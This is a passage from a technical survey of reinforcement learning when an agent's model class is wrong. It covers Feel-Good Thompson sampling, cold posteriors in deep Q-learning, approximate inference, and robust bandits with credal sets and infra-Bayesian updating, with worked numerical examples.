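Tempering also can't help an agent whose usual action yields no information. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions and $N$ equally likely models. Action 1 has a reward of 0.5 under every model. Action 2 has a reward of 1 under the true model and less than 0.5 under all the others. Thompson sampling tries action 2 only when it draws the true model, which has probability $1/N$ in each round, and the results of action 1 never change that probability. Its regret over $T$ rounds is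 at least $0.5\,T(1-1/N)^T$, which is about 184 for $N=T=1{,}000$. The model class contains the true model here, so the algorithm fails because it explores too little.

Zhang's remedy favours models that predict high rewards. Let $f_\theta(x,a)$ be the reward that model $\theta$ predicts for action $a$ in context $x$. The weight on $\theta$ is proportional to

$$b_0(\theta)\exp\Big(\sum_s\Big[-\eta\big(f_\theta(x_s,a_s)-r_s\big)^2+\lambda\min\big\{c,\max_a f_\theta(x_s,a)\big\}\Big]\Big),$$

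where the sum runs over past rounds, $r_s$ is the reward received, $\lambda$ sets the size of the optimistic bonus and $c$ caps it. The first term is an ordinary normal likelihood, with $\eta$ also covering the noise variance. In the example, the true model predicts a best reward of 1 and the others predict 0.5, so the bonus multiplies the odds of the true model by $e^{\lambda/2}$ every round, even if action 1 reveals nothing. With 1,000 models and $\lambda=1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, the median wait before the agent first draws the true model is about 160 rounds, compared with about 690 without the bonus.

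If the class contains the truth, Zhang proves that worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ for $K$ actions and $N$ models, which matches the best possible rate. For rewards linear in $d$ features, regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, whereas the known worst-case bounds for ordinary Thompson sampling are of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The proof requires tempering as well as the optimism bonus. It uses $\eta=0.25$. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct value is 2, so the likelihood is raised to the power 1/8. The analysis doesn't need the bonus if the prior and likelihood are correct and regret is averaged over the prior.

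When the hypothesis class is wrong, the bonus can help or hurt. The alternating firm expects a profit of 36 from the best price under its high model and 16 under its low one, so the bonus adds $20\lambda$ per period to the log-odds of the high model. If $\lambda$ is above 0.1, both drifts become positive and the firm settles on a price of 6, which doubles its loss from 2.5 to 5 per period. The threshold is also 0.1 for the firm that overestimates price sensitivity, but the higher price is better for that firm, so the bonus removes the risk of settling on the wrong price. The usual choice of $\lambda=1/\sqrt T$ falls below 0.1 when the horizon is longer than 100 periods, and the bonus then has a smaller effect in both cases.

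Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested the method on artificial and real problems. They conclude that it generally outperforms ordinary Thompson sampling when rewards follow a linear or logistic model, but their results offer little support for this. The table gives average regret over 10,000 rounds in a linear problem with 20 parameters. Both algorithms approximate the posterior by Langevin sampling, which follows the posterior's gradient with added noise. The second also corrects the error caused by taking finite steps.

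| Size of bonus $\lambda$ | Langevin sampling | Corrected Langevin sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Thompson sampling) | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.01 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 63.7 |
| 0.5 | 235.8 | 212.8 |
| 1 | 612.7 | 528.3 |

The only clear improvement in the table is at 0.1 with the simpler sampler. It is about two standard errors over ten runs, and the other sampler shows no such gain. In the logistic problem, a bonus of 0.5 slightly lowered regret with one sampler and slightly raised it with the other. With neural networks on six real datasets, the bonus clearly raised regret on some and had little effect on others. These results are consistent with Zhang's theorem, which concerns the worst case. In an ordinary problem, the agent often explores enough without a bonus, and a large one then reduces its reward.

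### Sharpened posteriors in deep Q-learning

Some experiments point towards sharpening the posterior instead of tempering it. In Q-learning, an agent learns each action's Q-value, the total future reward it expects after taking that action in a given state. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to predict these values by reducing the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the network's prediction and the sum of the immediate reward and the predicted value of the next state. A Bayesian version needs a prior over the network's weights and a likelihood for the errors, and most designers assume normal distributions for both.

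van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, raised the whole posterior, prior and likelihood together, to the power $1/\tau$. The temperature $\tau$ is 1 for ordinary Bayes, and lower temperatures concentrate the posterior on its most probable weights. Their agent used Thompson sampling with ten networks. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved as the temperature fell, even on the game for which they had tuned the agent at temperature 1. On Deep Sea, a task designed to be hard to explore, networks trained at temperature 0 also did better than samples from the posterior. This is surprising, because a posterior that understates uncertainty should make the agent explore too little. Researchers had already found this "cold posterior effect" in image classification.

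van der Vaart and colleagues then tested the assumptions. In all 19 environments examined, a statistical test rejected both the normal distribution and the logistic distribution, a common alternative, for the temporal-difference errors. With 8,192 errors per environment, such a test can detect deviations of about one percentage point, so a rejection alone doesn't show that the assumption does much harm. But the distributions also differed greatly in shape from one environment to another, which makes it hard to find a single likelihood that fits them all. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a normal prior allows, and a Laplace distribution fitted them better.

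Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation improved performance at temperature 1 without further tuning. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained in other environments did better still, and almost closed the gap between temperatures 1 and 0 in three games. Neither change made much difference at temperature 0. When the agent also used a likelihood fitted to each game, temperature 1 beat temperature 0 in every game except one where the agent failed to learn. But all these agents did much worse than those with only a fitted prior, probably because the fitted likelihood had a sharp peak that made the networks hard to train. The results are good evidence that the prior matters, but they don't show that a more accurate likelihood gives a better agent. In his dissertation, *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Vaart (2026) calls misspecification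 the most notable problem facing such methods.

Tempering and sharpening correct opposite errors. With normal noise, raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ is the same as dividing the assumed noise variance by $\eta$. If the real standard deviation is 1 and the agent assumes 0.5, it gives the data four times too much weight, and a power of 1/4 corrects this. If it assumes 2, it gives the data a quarter of the proper weight, and a power of 4 corrects this. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression gives the data too much weight. Deep Q-learning may partly be a case of too little weight, since games with little randomness can produce very small errors once the agent has learned to play. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tuning at temperature 1 included the assumed noise level. Sharpening also moves weight away from networks that a poor prior makes too probable, which fits the finding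 that better priors reduce the effect.

### Approximate posteriors

An agent may also change its update rule unintentionally. The exact posterior of a neural network is too complex to compute, so the agent samples from an approximation. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that even a small error in the approximation can make regret grow in proportion to the horizon if the error persists.

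The error can cause too much or too little exploration. Suppose the exact posterior is certain that arm A is better, and the approximation leaves a probability of 0.01 on arm B. The KL divergence of the approximation $q$ from the posterior $p$, $D(p\,\|\,q)$, is only 0.01, but the agent pulls the worse arm once in a hundred rounds forever. Now suppose the exact posterior gives probability 0.01 to arm B being better, and the approximation rounds this to zero, so the reverse divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.01. If B really is better and A gives no information about which arm is better, the agent never tries B and the posterior never changes. Variational inference, a widely used method, minimises this reverse divergence, so it can produce the second error.

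Phan and colleagues also simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the worse arm. One approximation multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, and the other by 0.3. For a normal posterior, this amounts to raising the whole density to a power of about 1/20 or 11, respectively. Both approximations increased regret over 100 rounds, so tempering and sharpening can each do harm when the likelihood is correct. The algorithm kept trying the worse arm with the wide posterior and mostly stayed with that arm with the narrow one.

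Forced exploration repairs the second error. In round $t$ the agent picks an arm at random with probability $p_t$, where $p_t$ goes to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite. With $p_t=1/t$, the agent makes only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds. Every arm still gets unlimited trials in the long run, so the exact posterior becomes certain of the best arm. If $D(q\,\|\,p)$ stays below a fixed limit, the approximation must become certain of that arm too. For example, suppose the limit is 1 and the exact posterior gives the worse arm a one-in-a-million probability of being best. The approximation can then give it at most about 10 per cent, and this maximum goes to zero as the posterior becomes more certain. Regret per round therefore goes to zero, though the theorem gives no rate. The exploration added to universal agents must also never stop completely.

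Random choices can't correct the first error, because the agent already has enough data and still returns to the worse arm because of its approximation. They don't correct a wrong hypothesis class either, since the alternating firm already tries both prices often enough.

### Choosing models by the reward they lead to

All these methods still evaluate models mainly by how well they predict. In *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, Joseph and colleagues (2013) considered robots whose class of models can't represent the real dynamics. Learners usually pick the model with the smallest prediction error, and the alternative is to pick the one that leads to the policy with the most reward.

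For the alternating firm, this replaces an endless cycle with a comparison between an average profit of 21 per period at the high price and 26 at the low one. The noise in profit has a standard deviation equal to the price, so 19 periods at each price would separate the two averages by about three standard errors. The trial would cost no more than the firm's usual alternation, and the firm could then charge 4 permanently.

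The method can only find policies that some model in the class recommends, so this firm would never reach the best price of about 4.17. It also makes poor use of data if the agent has to try each model's policy separately. A firm with a thousand models might have to test a thousand prices, whereas a good model of demand lets it predict sales at one price from sales at another.

*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. In a small MDP, the paper restricted the size of the parameters so that the model class could no longer represent the true MDP. The model trained for reward led to better policies than the one trained for likelihood. The experiment calculated expected reward exactly, so it shows which model is better but not how much data an agent would need to find it.

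A model chosen for prediction can sometimes lead to good decisions even though it predicts badly. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give conditions under which standard algorithms learn the best policy even with a badly misspecified class. The fitted model only needs to rank the best action first. Suppose a class assumes that arm A gives reward $\theta$ and arm B gives $\theta/2$, while the true rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. No value of $\theta$ fits both arms, but every positive value ranks A first, so the agent loses nothing. If the true rewards are instead 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, every positive value still ranks A first. The agent then keeps pulling A and loses 0.1 per pull forever, even though $\theta=0.5$ perfectly predicts the rewards it sees.

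## Replacing the single prior with sets of models

In all the methods so far, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The firm with the wrong slope had to predict the whole distribution of sales at each price, even if it knew only that the slope lay between 1 and 1.5. A prior over slopes would overstate that knowledge, because it also specifies how likely each slope is and usually implies that the slope stays the same from day to day.

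The alternative is to let a hypothesis describe the world only in part. The agent then tries to get at least the reward that a true partial description guarantees. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) traces the idea to philosophy, statistics and economics. Isaac Levi represented beliefs by sets of probability distributions, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain natural axioms judges each option by its worst expected result. Vanessa Kosoy has since developed the idea into a theory of learning.

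### Credal sets and maximin choice

A credal set $\mathcal K$ is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Maximin choice takes the action whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable member of the set:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,\min_{P\in\mathcal K}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P}[r(a,y)].$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a ticket pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from it is red. Suppose the ticket costs 40 dollars and the agent's credal set contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7. Buying the ticket has an expected gain between −10 and 30 dollars, and declining gains 0. The agent declines, and by the same calculation it also declines a 40-dollar ticket on black.

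A Bayesian agent would buy at least one of the tickets, because the probabilities of red and black sum to 1, so at least one ticket must be worth 50 dollars or more. In experiments, people usually value both tickets below the corresponding tickets for an urn known to hold 50 balls of each colour, which no choice of priors for the two urns can explain.

A maximin agent can also gain by randomising, which a Bayesian agent never needs to do. If a fair coin decides which colour the agent bets on, the ticket has an expected value of 50 dollars whatever the urn contains, so it is worth buying for 40.

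### Robust bandits

In these examples the credal set is known. Kosoy's bandit problem, now called the robust bandit, makes it something to learn. Each hypothesis $\theta$ assigns a credal set $\mathcal K_\theta(x)$ to every arm $x$. One hypothesis, $\theta^*$, is true, and the agent doesn't know which. In each round:

1. The agent picks an arm $x_t$.
2. An adversary picks any distribution $P_t$ in $\mathcal K_{\theta^*}(x_t)$, and may take the whole history into account.
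3. The agent sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from $P_t$ and receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$, where $r$ is a known function.

The adversary stands for everything that the hypothesis leaves open, and it need not be hostile. The guaranteed value of an arm and the regret are

$$v_\theta(x)=\min_{P\in\mathcal K_\theta(x)}\mathbb E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],\qquad \text{Regret}_T=T\max_x v_{\theta^*}(x)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

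This weakens realizability considerably, because the class no longer has to contain the true environment, only a true statement about it. Suppose the firm may charge any price from 2 to 7, and hypothesis $\omega$ says that average sales at price $p$ are between $\omega-1.5p$ and $\omega-p$. If real demand is $12.5-1.5p$, the hypothesis $\omega=12.5$ is true, although it doesn't specify the slope, and it would stay true if the slope changed every day within the stated range. The profit it guarantees at price $p$ is $p(12.5-1.5p)$, so a firm with low regret earns about 26.04 per period, the most the real demand curve allows.

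The benchmark is less demanding when the environment is better than the hypothesis guarantees. If real demand is $12.5-p$ instead, every hypothesis with $\omega$ between 12.5 and 13.5 is true, and the best guarantee among them is 30.4, at a price of 4.5. The firm earns 36 at that price, so its regret is negative. It could earn 39.1 by charging 6.25, but it can meet the benchmark without ever finding this out. Vaguer hypotheses are more likely to include a true one, but that hypothesis guarantees less.

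The firm could avoid this loss if it had only a few prices to choose from. Adversarial bandit algorithms such as Exp3 do nearly as well as the best fixed arm in hindsight, whatever generates the rewards. But their regret grows with the number of arms, and with infinitely many arms they need the rewards in each round to vary regularly across arms. Robust bandits only need the credal set to vary regularly across arms.

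Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, where a small change might send everyone the other way. The hypothesis fixes the expected total number of trips but does not specify how they split between the two destinations. If the crossings on the two roads allow the same range of light durations, the setting with the best guaranteed outcome makes drivers on both roads wait equally long, because then the split no longer matters. For a family of problems that includes this one, Kosoy proved regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

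### Which classes an agent can learn

Some classes of partial hypotheses are too hard for any algorithm to learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) characterises the learnable ones by extending the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much an agent can lose when the true model is one that its actions fail to distinguish from its current estimate.

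Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate, let $\theta(x)$ be the distribution of outcomes that model $\theta$ predicts for arm $x$, and let $p$ be the probabilities with which the agent chooses its arms. One version of the coefficient is

$$\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\hat\theta)=\min_p\,\max_\theta\Big\{\max_{x'}v_\theta(x')-\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[v_\theta(x)]\;:\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[h^2(\hat\theta(x),\theta(x))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

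where $h^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)})^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions. The maximum covers only models that would look much like the estimate under $p$.

For example, take a safe arm that pays 0.5 and a second arm that the agent estimates to be a fair coin, when its true chance of paying may be $0.5+\Delta$ or $0.5-\Delta$. If the agent pulls each arm half the time, the average squared distance is about $\Delta^2/4$, so it can't rule out models with $\Delta$ up to about $2\varepsilon$. Whichever chance is the true one, the agent loses $\Delta/2$ per pull, which is at most about $\varepsilon$ for these models. Over $T$ pulls it can detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $1/\sqrt T$, so a loss of $\varepsilon$ per pull adds up to about $\sqrt T$. The all-or-nothing arm is far easier to test. If the agent estimates that it never pays, pulling it with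 a probability just above $\varepsilon^2$ rules out the alternative, and the loss is only about $\varepsilon^2/2$ per pull.

Appel and Kosoy make three changes for credal sets. A hypothesis counts as close to the estimate if the estimate lies in or near the hypothesis's credal set. The agent's reward comes from the estimate instead of the hypothesis's worst case, since the real environment may be better than the worst case. The cutoff is gradual, so a model at twice the permitted squared distance still gets half weight.

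The agent also needs estimates that agree with true hypotheses and don't keep overestimating reward. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. If the actual average is 0.8 and the estimator always predicts 0.9, both the data and the prediction are consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent keeps expecting too much. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the market's forecasts fall outside that hypothesis's credal sets, and an extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays constant. A bettor that kept profiting reliably would end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so both kinds of error must stay small.

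They prove that an agent can achieve regret of order $T^q$ for some $q<1$ if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimation errors grow more slowly than $T$. No agent can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power. The exact rate often remains open. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring estimation errors, and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt T$.

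The theory also covers MDPs in which each action leads to a credal set over next states and rewards. For $T$ episodes of $L$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret is of order $L\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and adjusting for a different scale of rewards, the new bound is smaller once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions. Appel and Kosoy give no efficient algorithm that achieves the new bound. Their weaker benchmark is essential because, for some of these MDPs, regret against the best action in hindsight is exponential in episode length.

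### An efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak supply an efficient algorithm for one class of robust bandits. Arms and outcomes are points in two Euclidean balls, with dimensions $d_X$ and $d_D$, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a system of linear equations,

$$Ay+Bx+c=0,$$

that the mean outcome $y$ must satisfy when the agent pulls arm $x$. The credal set contains every distribution on the outcome ball whose mean does so. The ordinary linear bandit is a special case, with the reward as the outcome and a single equation that fixes its mean. Its lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ therefore applies here too.

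The solutions of the equations must also not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball. Suppose outcomes lie in a disc of radius 1, an equation fixes the first coordinate, and the reward is the second. If the first coordinate is exactly 1, the second must be 0. If it is 0.99, the second can be as low as −0.14, so near the edge an error of 0.01 in the equation changes the guaranteed reward by 0.14. A number $S$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the class must stay from tangency.

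Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simple learner. It combines the arm and the mean outcome in one vector $w=(1,x,y)$, so the equations say that $w$ lies in some unknown linear subspace. If the agent saw mean outcomes without noise, each surprising one would reveal a new direction of that subspace. With noise, it can't add a whole direction with certainty. It keeps an ellipsoid instead, $\{w: w^\top V^{-1}w\le1\}$, which starts as a small ball and contains the combinations that the agent currently treats as possible. The agent works in blocks of $n$ rounds:

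1. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, it picks such an arm. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst outcome in the ellipsoid gives the highest reward.
2. It pulls this arm $n$ times and averages the outcomes.
3. If the resulting vector $\bar w$ lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds $\bar w\bar w^\top$ to $V$, which stretches the ellipsoid in that direction.

The choice of arm is optimistic, because a small ellipsoid omits bad outcomes that the agent hasn't met yet. Each stretch more than doubles the determinant of $V$, so there can be only about $\ln n$ stretches, and a block that causes one loses at most an amount proportional to $n$. In every other full block, the average outcome is one the agent had allowed for, so the reward is at least as high as promised. The promise is too low by at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. Ignoring logarithms, total regret is of order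 $n+T/\sqrt n$, which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $n=T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds and both terms are 10,000.

The better learner doesn't wait for a block to finish when the outcomes are already far from what it expected. It scores each arm by

$$\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,w^\top V^{-1}w\big],$$

so outcomes outside the ellipsoid count, but with a penalty. It ends a block after $n$ rounds if $n\,\bar w^\top V^{-1}\bar w$ has reached 1. A large surprise ends the block within a few rounds, and a small one takes longer. A block loses about $\lambda+n/\lambda$, there are only about $\ln T$ blocks, and $\lambda=\sqrt T$ gives total regret of order $\sqrt T$. The two terms in the example fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement, which it made from their notes and earlier results.

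To choose an arm, the agent maximises a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a single joint maximisation. This problem isn't concave, but its number of quadratic constraints doesn't grow with the dimension, so an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve it to high accuracy in polynomial time.

The guarantee describes how regret grows but gives little information about its size in practice. For example, when arms and outcomes are two-dimensional, $S=0.5$, and rewards depend only on the outcome and lie between −1 and 1, the explicit bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon passes a trillion rounds.

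### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Slight generalisations of this class are NP-hard to learn, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for learning them.

| Change to the linear problem | Result | Hard problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| arms form a simplex | still efficient, by running Exp3 on the corners | none |
| outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard | splitting a graph to cut the most edges |
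| arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard | splitting a graph to cut the most edges |
| outcome coefficients $A$ depend linearly on the arm | NP-hard | finding a clique |

The restriction in the row about outcomes is serious, because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. An agent whose hypotheses are linear constraints on these probabilities therefore can't rely on the efficient learner.

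On the cube, finding the best arm can require finding the split of a graph's vertices that cuts the most edges. An arm assigns each vertex $i$ a number $x_i$ between −1 and 1. For every edge, the hypothesis sets one coordinate of the mean outcome to a small multiple of the difference $x_i-x_j$. The reward is one further coordinate, which the hypothesis leaves free. Larger differences leave less room in the outcome ball for a bad reward, so the best arm maximises the sum of their squares. That maximum lies at a corner of the cube, where every $x_i$ is 1 or −1. Only edges between vertices of opposite sign then add to the sum, so the best arm is the assignment of signs that cuts the most edges.

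In this example, planning is hard even if the agent knows the true hypothesis. Learning is therefore hard too, because a fast learner could be used to plan by running it against a simulated worst case of the known hypothesis and picking one of its arms at random. Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning. In another construction, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of $k$ vertices and the best arm corresponds to the same group, so planning is trivial. But the observations may show only a graph in which the hidden group forms a clique (a set of vertices all joined to each other), and a learner with low regret would have to find a clique of size $k$.

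### Updating a set of models

The bandit algorithms above replace the posterior with an ellipsoid or a market. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, stays closer to Bayes' rule. A maximin agent that updates its credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each member on the evidence, can abandon its own plans.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportion. If the drawn ball is yellow, the agent gets 1. If not, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, then bets on red or black for a prize of 1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth exactly 2/3, because black and yellow together make up two thirds of the urn. Planning to bet on red is worth only 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls, so the agent plans to bet on black. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, conditioning each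 distribution puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents the switch by keeping the value of the branches that the evidence ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version for finite problems. Each member of the set is a pair $(m,b)$ of a measure $m$, whose weights need not sum to 1, and an offset $b\ge0$. The pair values a plan with return $f$ at $m(f)+b$, where $m(f)$ is the weighted sum of the returns. If the agent observes event $L$, and $g$ is the return it would have had otherwise, then

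$$(m,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(m\mathbf 1_L,\;\,b+m(\mathbf 1_{\text{not }L}\,g)\big).$$

In the urn example, two extreme members determine the result:

| Contents of the urn | Weight left on red / black | Offset from yellow | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no black balls | 1/3 / 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| no yellow balls | 1/3 / 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, so the agent keeps to its plan. This is true in general, because the new value of each option equals the value of the whole plan under the same pair before the observation. A final rescaling of the set doesn't change the ranking. If the set contains only one pair, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

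Consistency makes the agent's choice depend on what it would have received in a case that it knows didn't occur, which some will find odd. If a yellow ball paid 0 instead of 1, the offsets would vanish and the agent would bet on red after seeing the same evidence.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their program only has to store and update the set's existing corners, because the update never creates new ones. When the set contained a single pair, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as expected.

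Aryal and colleagues test Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, using one arm that pays with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 and another that pays with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. The chances may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout, and no run of good results from the first arm would change its choice. Its worst possible regret is 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian agent that always pulls the first arm. But the Bayesian agents they compared it with had priors concentrated on corners of the permitted range, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. Maximising worst-case reward also does not minimise worst-case regret, since an agent that pulled the second arm with probability 0.625 would have an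 expected regret of at most 0.19 per pull.

A more revealing experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1 per cent and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

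| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling with the wrong prior did almost as badly as the other misinformed Bayesian agent, with a median regret of 595. These results show that the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage over a Bayesian agent with a wrong prior, but the prior has to be very wrong. Once an agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, that arm's expected advantage is $0.4-10\alpha$ per pull if the world is risky with probability $\alpha$. A Bayesian agent is therefore cautious too if its prior probability of a risky world is above about 4 per cent. In mostly safe worlds, the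 infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, which means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to explore. The study is a workshop paper and covers only problems with unchanging states, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. The agents' regret still grows in proportion to the horizon.

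### Reading a universal prior as a set

Universal priors already contain something like a credal set. They include environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and in some of these the probabilities of the possible next observations sum to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next.

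Suppose an environment gives one observation probability 0.5 and another 0.3, and the agent values them at 1 and 0.4. If the missing 0.2 means death, with a value of 0, the expected value is 0.62. If it means ignorance, the environment represents every distribution that gives the two observations at least 0.5 and 0.3. The worst of these puts the missing 0.2 on the second observation, for a value of 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter calculate such values with the Choquet integral, a standard tool of imprecise probability, and recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case. Treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior, because its threat of zero reward forever can be a prediction with no probability missing.

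### Whether a maximin agent explores enough

An agent that expects the worst from anything unfamiliar will leave it alone, as the infra-Bayesian agent did in safe worlds. The robust bandit learners avoid this by assuming the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves unspecified. They are optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so they keep trying arms that might have a high guaranteed value.

The trap experiment can be set up either way. Suppose the agent knows which arm is suspect, and its class contains a safe hypothesis and a risky one. Testing the arm until the first catastrophe loses 9.6 per pull in a risky world, for an average total of 960 if the horizon is long enough. Avoiding the arm loses 0.4 per pull in a safe world. Over 100 pulls, the worst-case regret is 40 for avoiding the arm and about 610 for testing it. Over 10,000 pulls, it is 4,000 for avoiding the arm and 960 for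 testing it. If the horizon is long, an agent therefore has to test the arm for its regret per round to go to zero under both hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy point out that such an agent also does well when nothing in the environment is hostile. Its average reward approaches or exceeds the best guarantee that any true hypothesis gives. In a safe world that guarantee is 0.7, the suspect arm's full value.

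But if the designer puts the safe and risky possibilities into one credal set, the best guaranteed reward is the other arm's 0.3. An agent that never tests the suspect arm then has no regret, even though in a safe world it earns 0.4 less per pull than it could. The designer must judge whether a single set fits the problem, since the theory does not determine this. It fits if something could switch the trap on at any time, because a thousand safe pulls would then be no evidence about the next one, but it doesn't fit if the arm's safety is fixed.

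The guarantees also depend on the agent being able to continue after a bad result. In a bandit, later rounds can outweigh a reward of −1,000, and in the episodic problems each episode starts afresh. Traps that can end all future reward rule out low regret, as they do for agents with a single prior. Infra-Bayesian updating doesn't solve the exploration problem by itself. Its special cases include ordinary Bayesian agents, such as the planner with the Beta$(40,60)$ prior that never tries the better coin.

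## How much can be guaranteed when the class is only nearly right

A partial hypothesis can be exactly true even if no detailed model is, but most designers still use a detailed model that they know is slightly wrong, such as a linear one. They expect a small modelling error to cause a small loss, which is usually true for prediction. But an agent that chooses its own data can lose many times the size of the error, and no algorithm can avoid all of that loss.

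### A good arm that the features hide

Suppose a bandit has $m$ arms and the agent knows $d$ numbers, or features, about each one. A linear model predicts that arm $a$ pays $x_a\cdot\theta$ on average, where $x_a$ is the list of features and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. The approximation error is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some $\theta$ satisfies

$$|\mu_a-x_a\cdot\theta|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every arm }a,$$

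where $\mu_a$ is the true mean reward. If $\varepsilon=0$ and there is no noise, $d$ well-chosen pulls determine $\theta$ and therefore the reward of every arm, even if there are a million.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show how much can change when $\varepsilon$ is positive. For some sets of features, every algorithm faces a problem with approximation error at most $\varepsilon$ on which its regret is at least

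$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\ln m}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\min(T,\,m-1)}{2}.$$

The last factor in the published theorem is $\min(T,(m-1)/2)$. At horizons shorter than $m$, this is up to a third larger than the argument proves. The square root exceeds 1 only if $d-1 > 8\ln m$, so the result matters for problems with many features.

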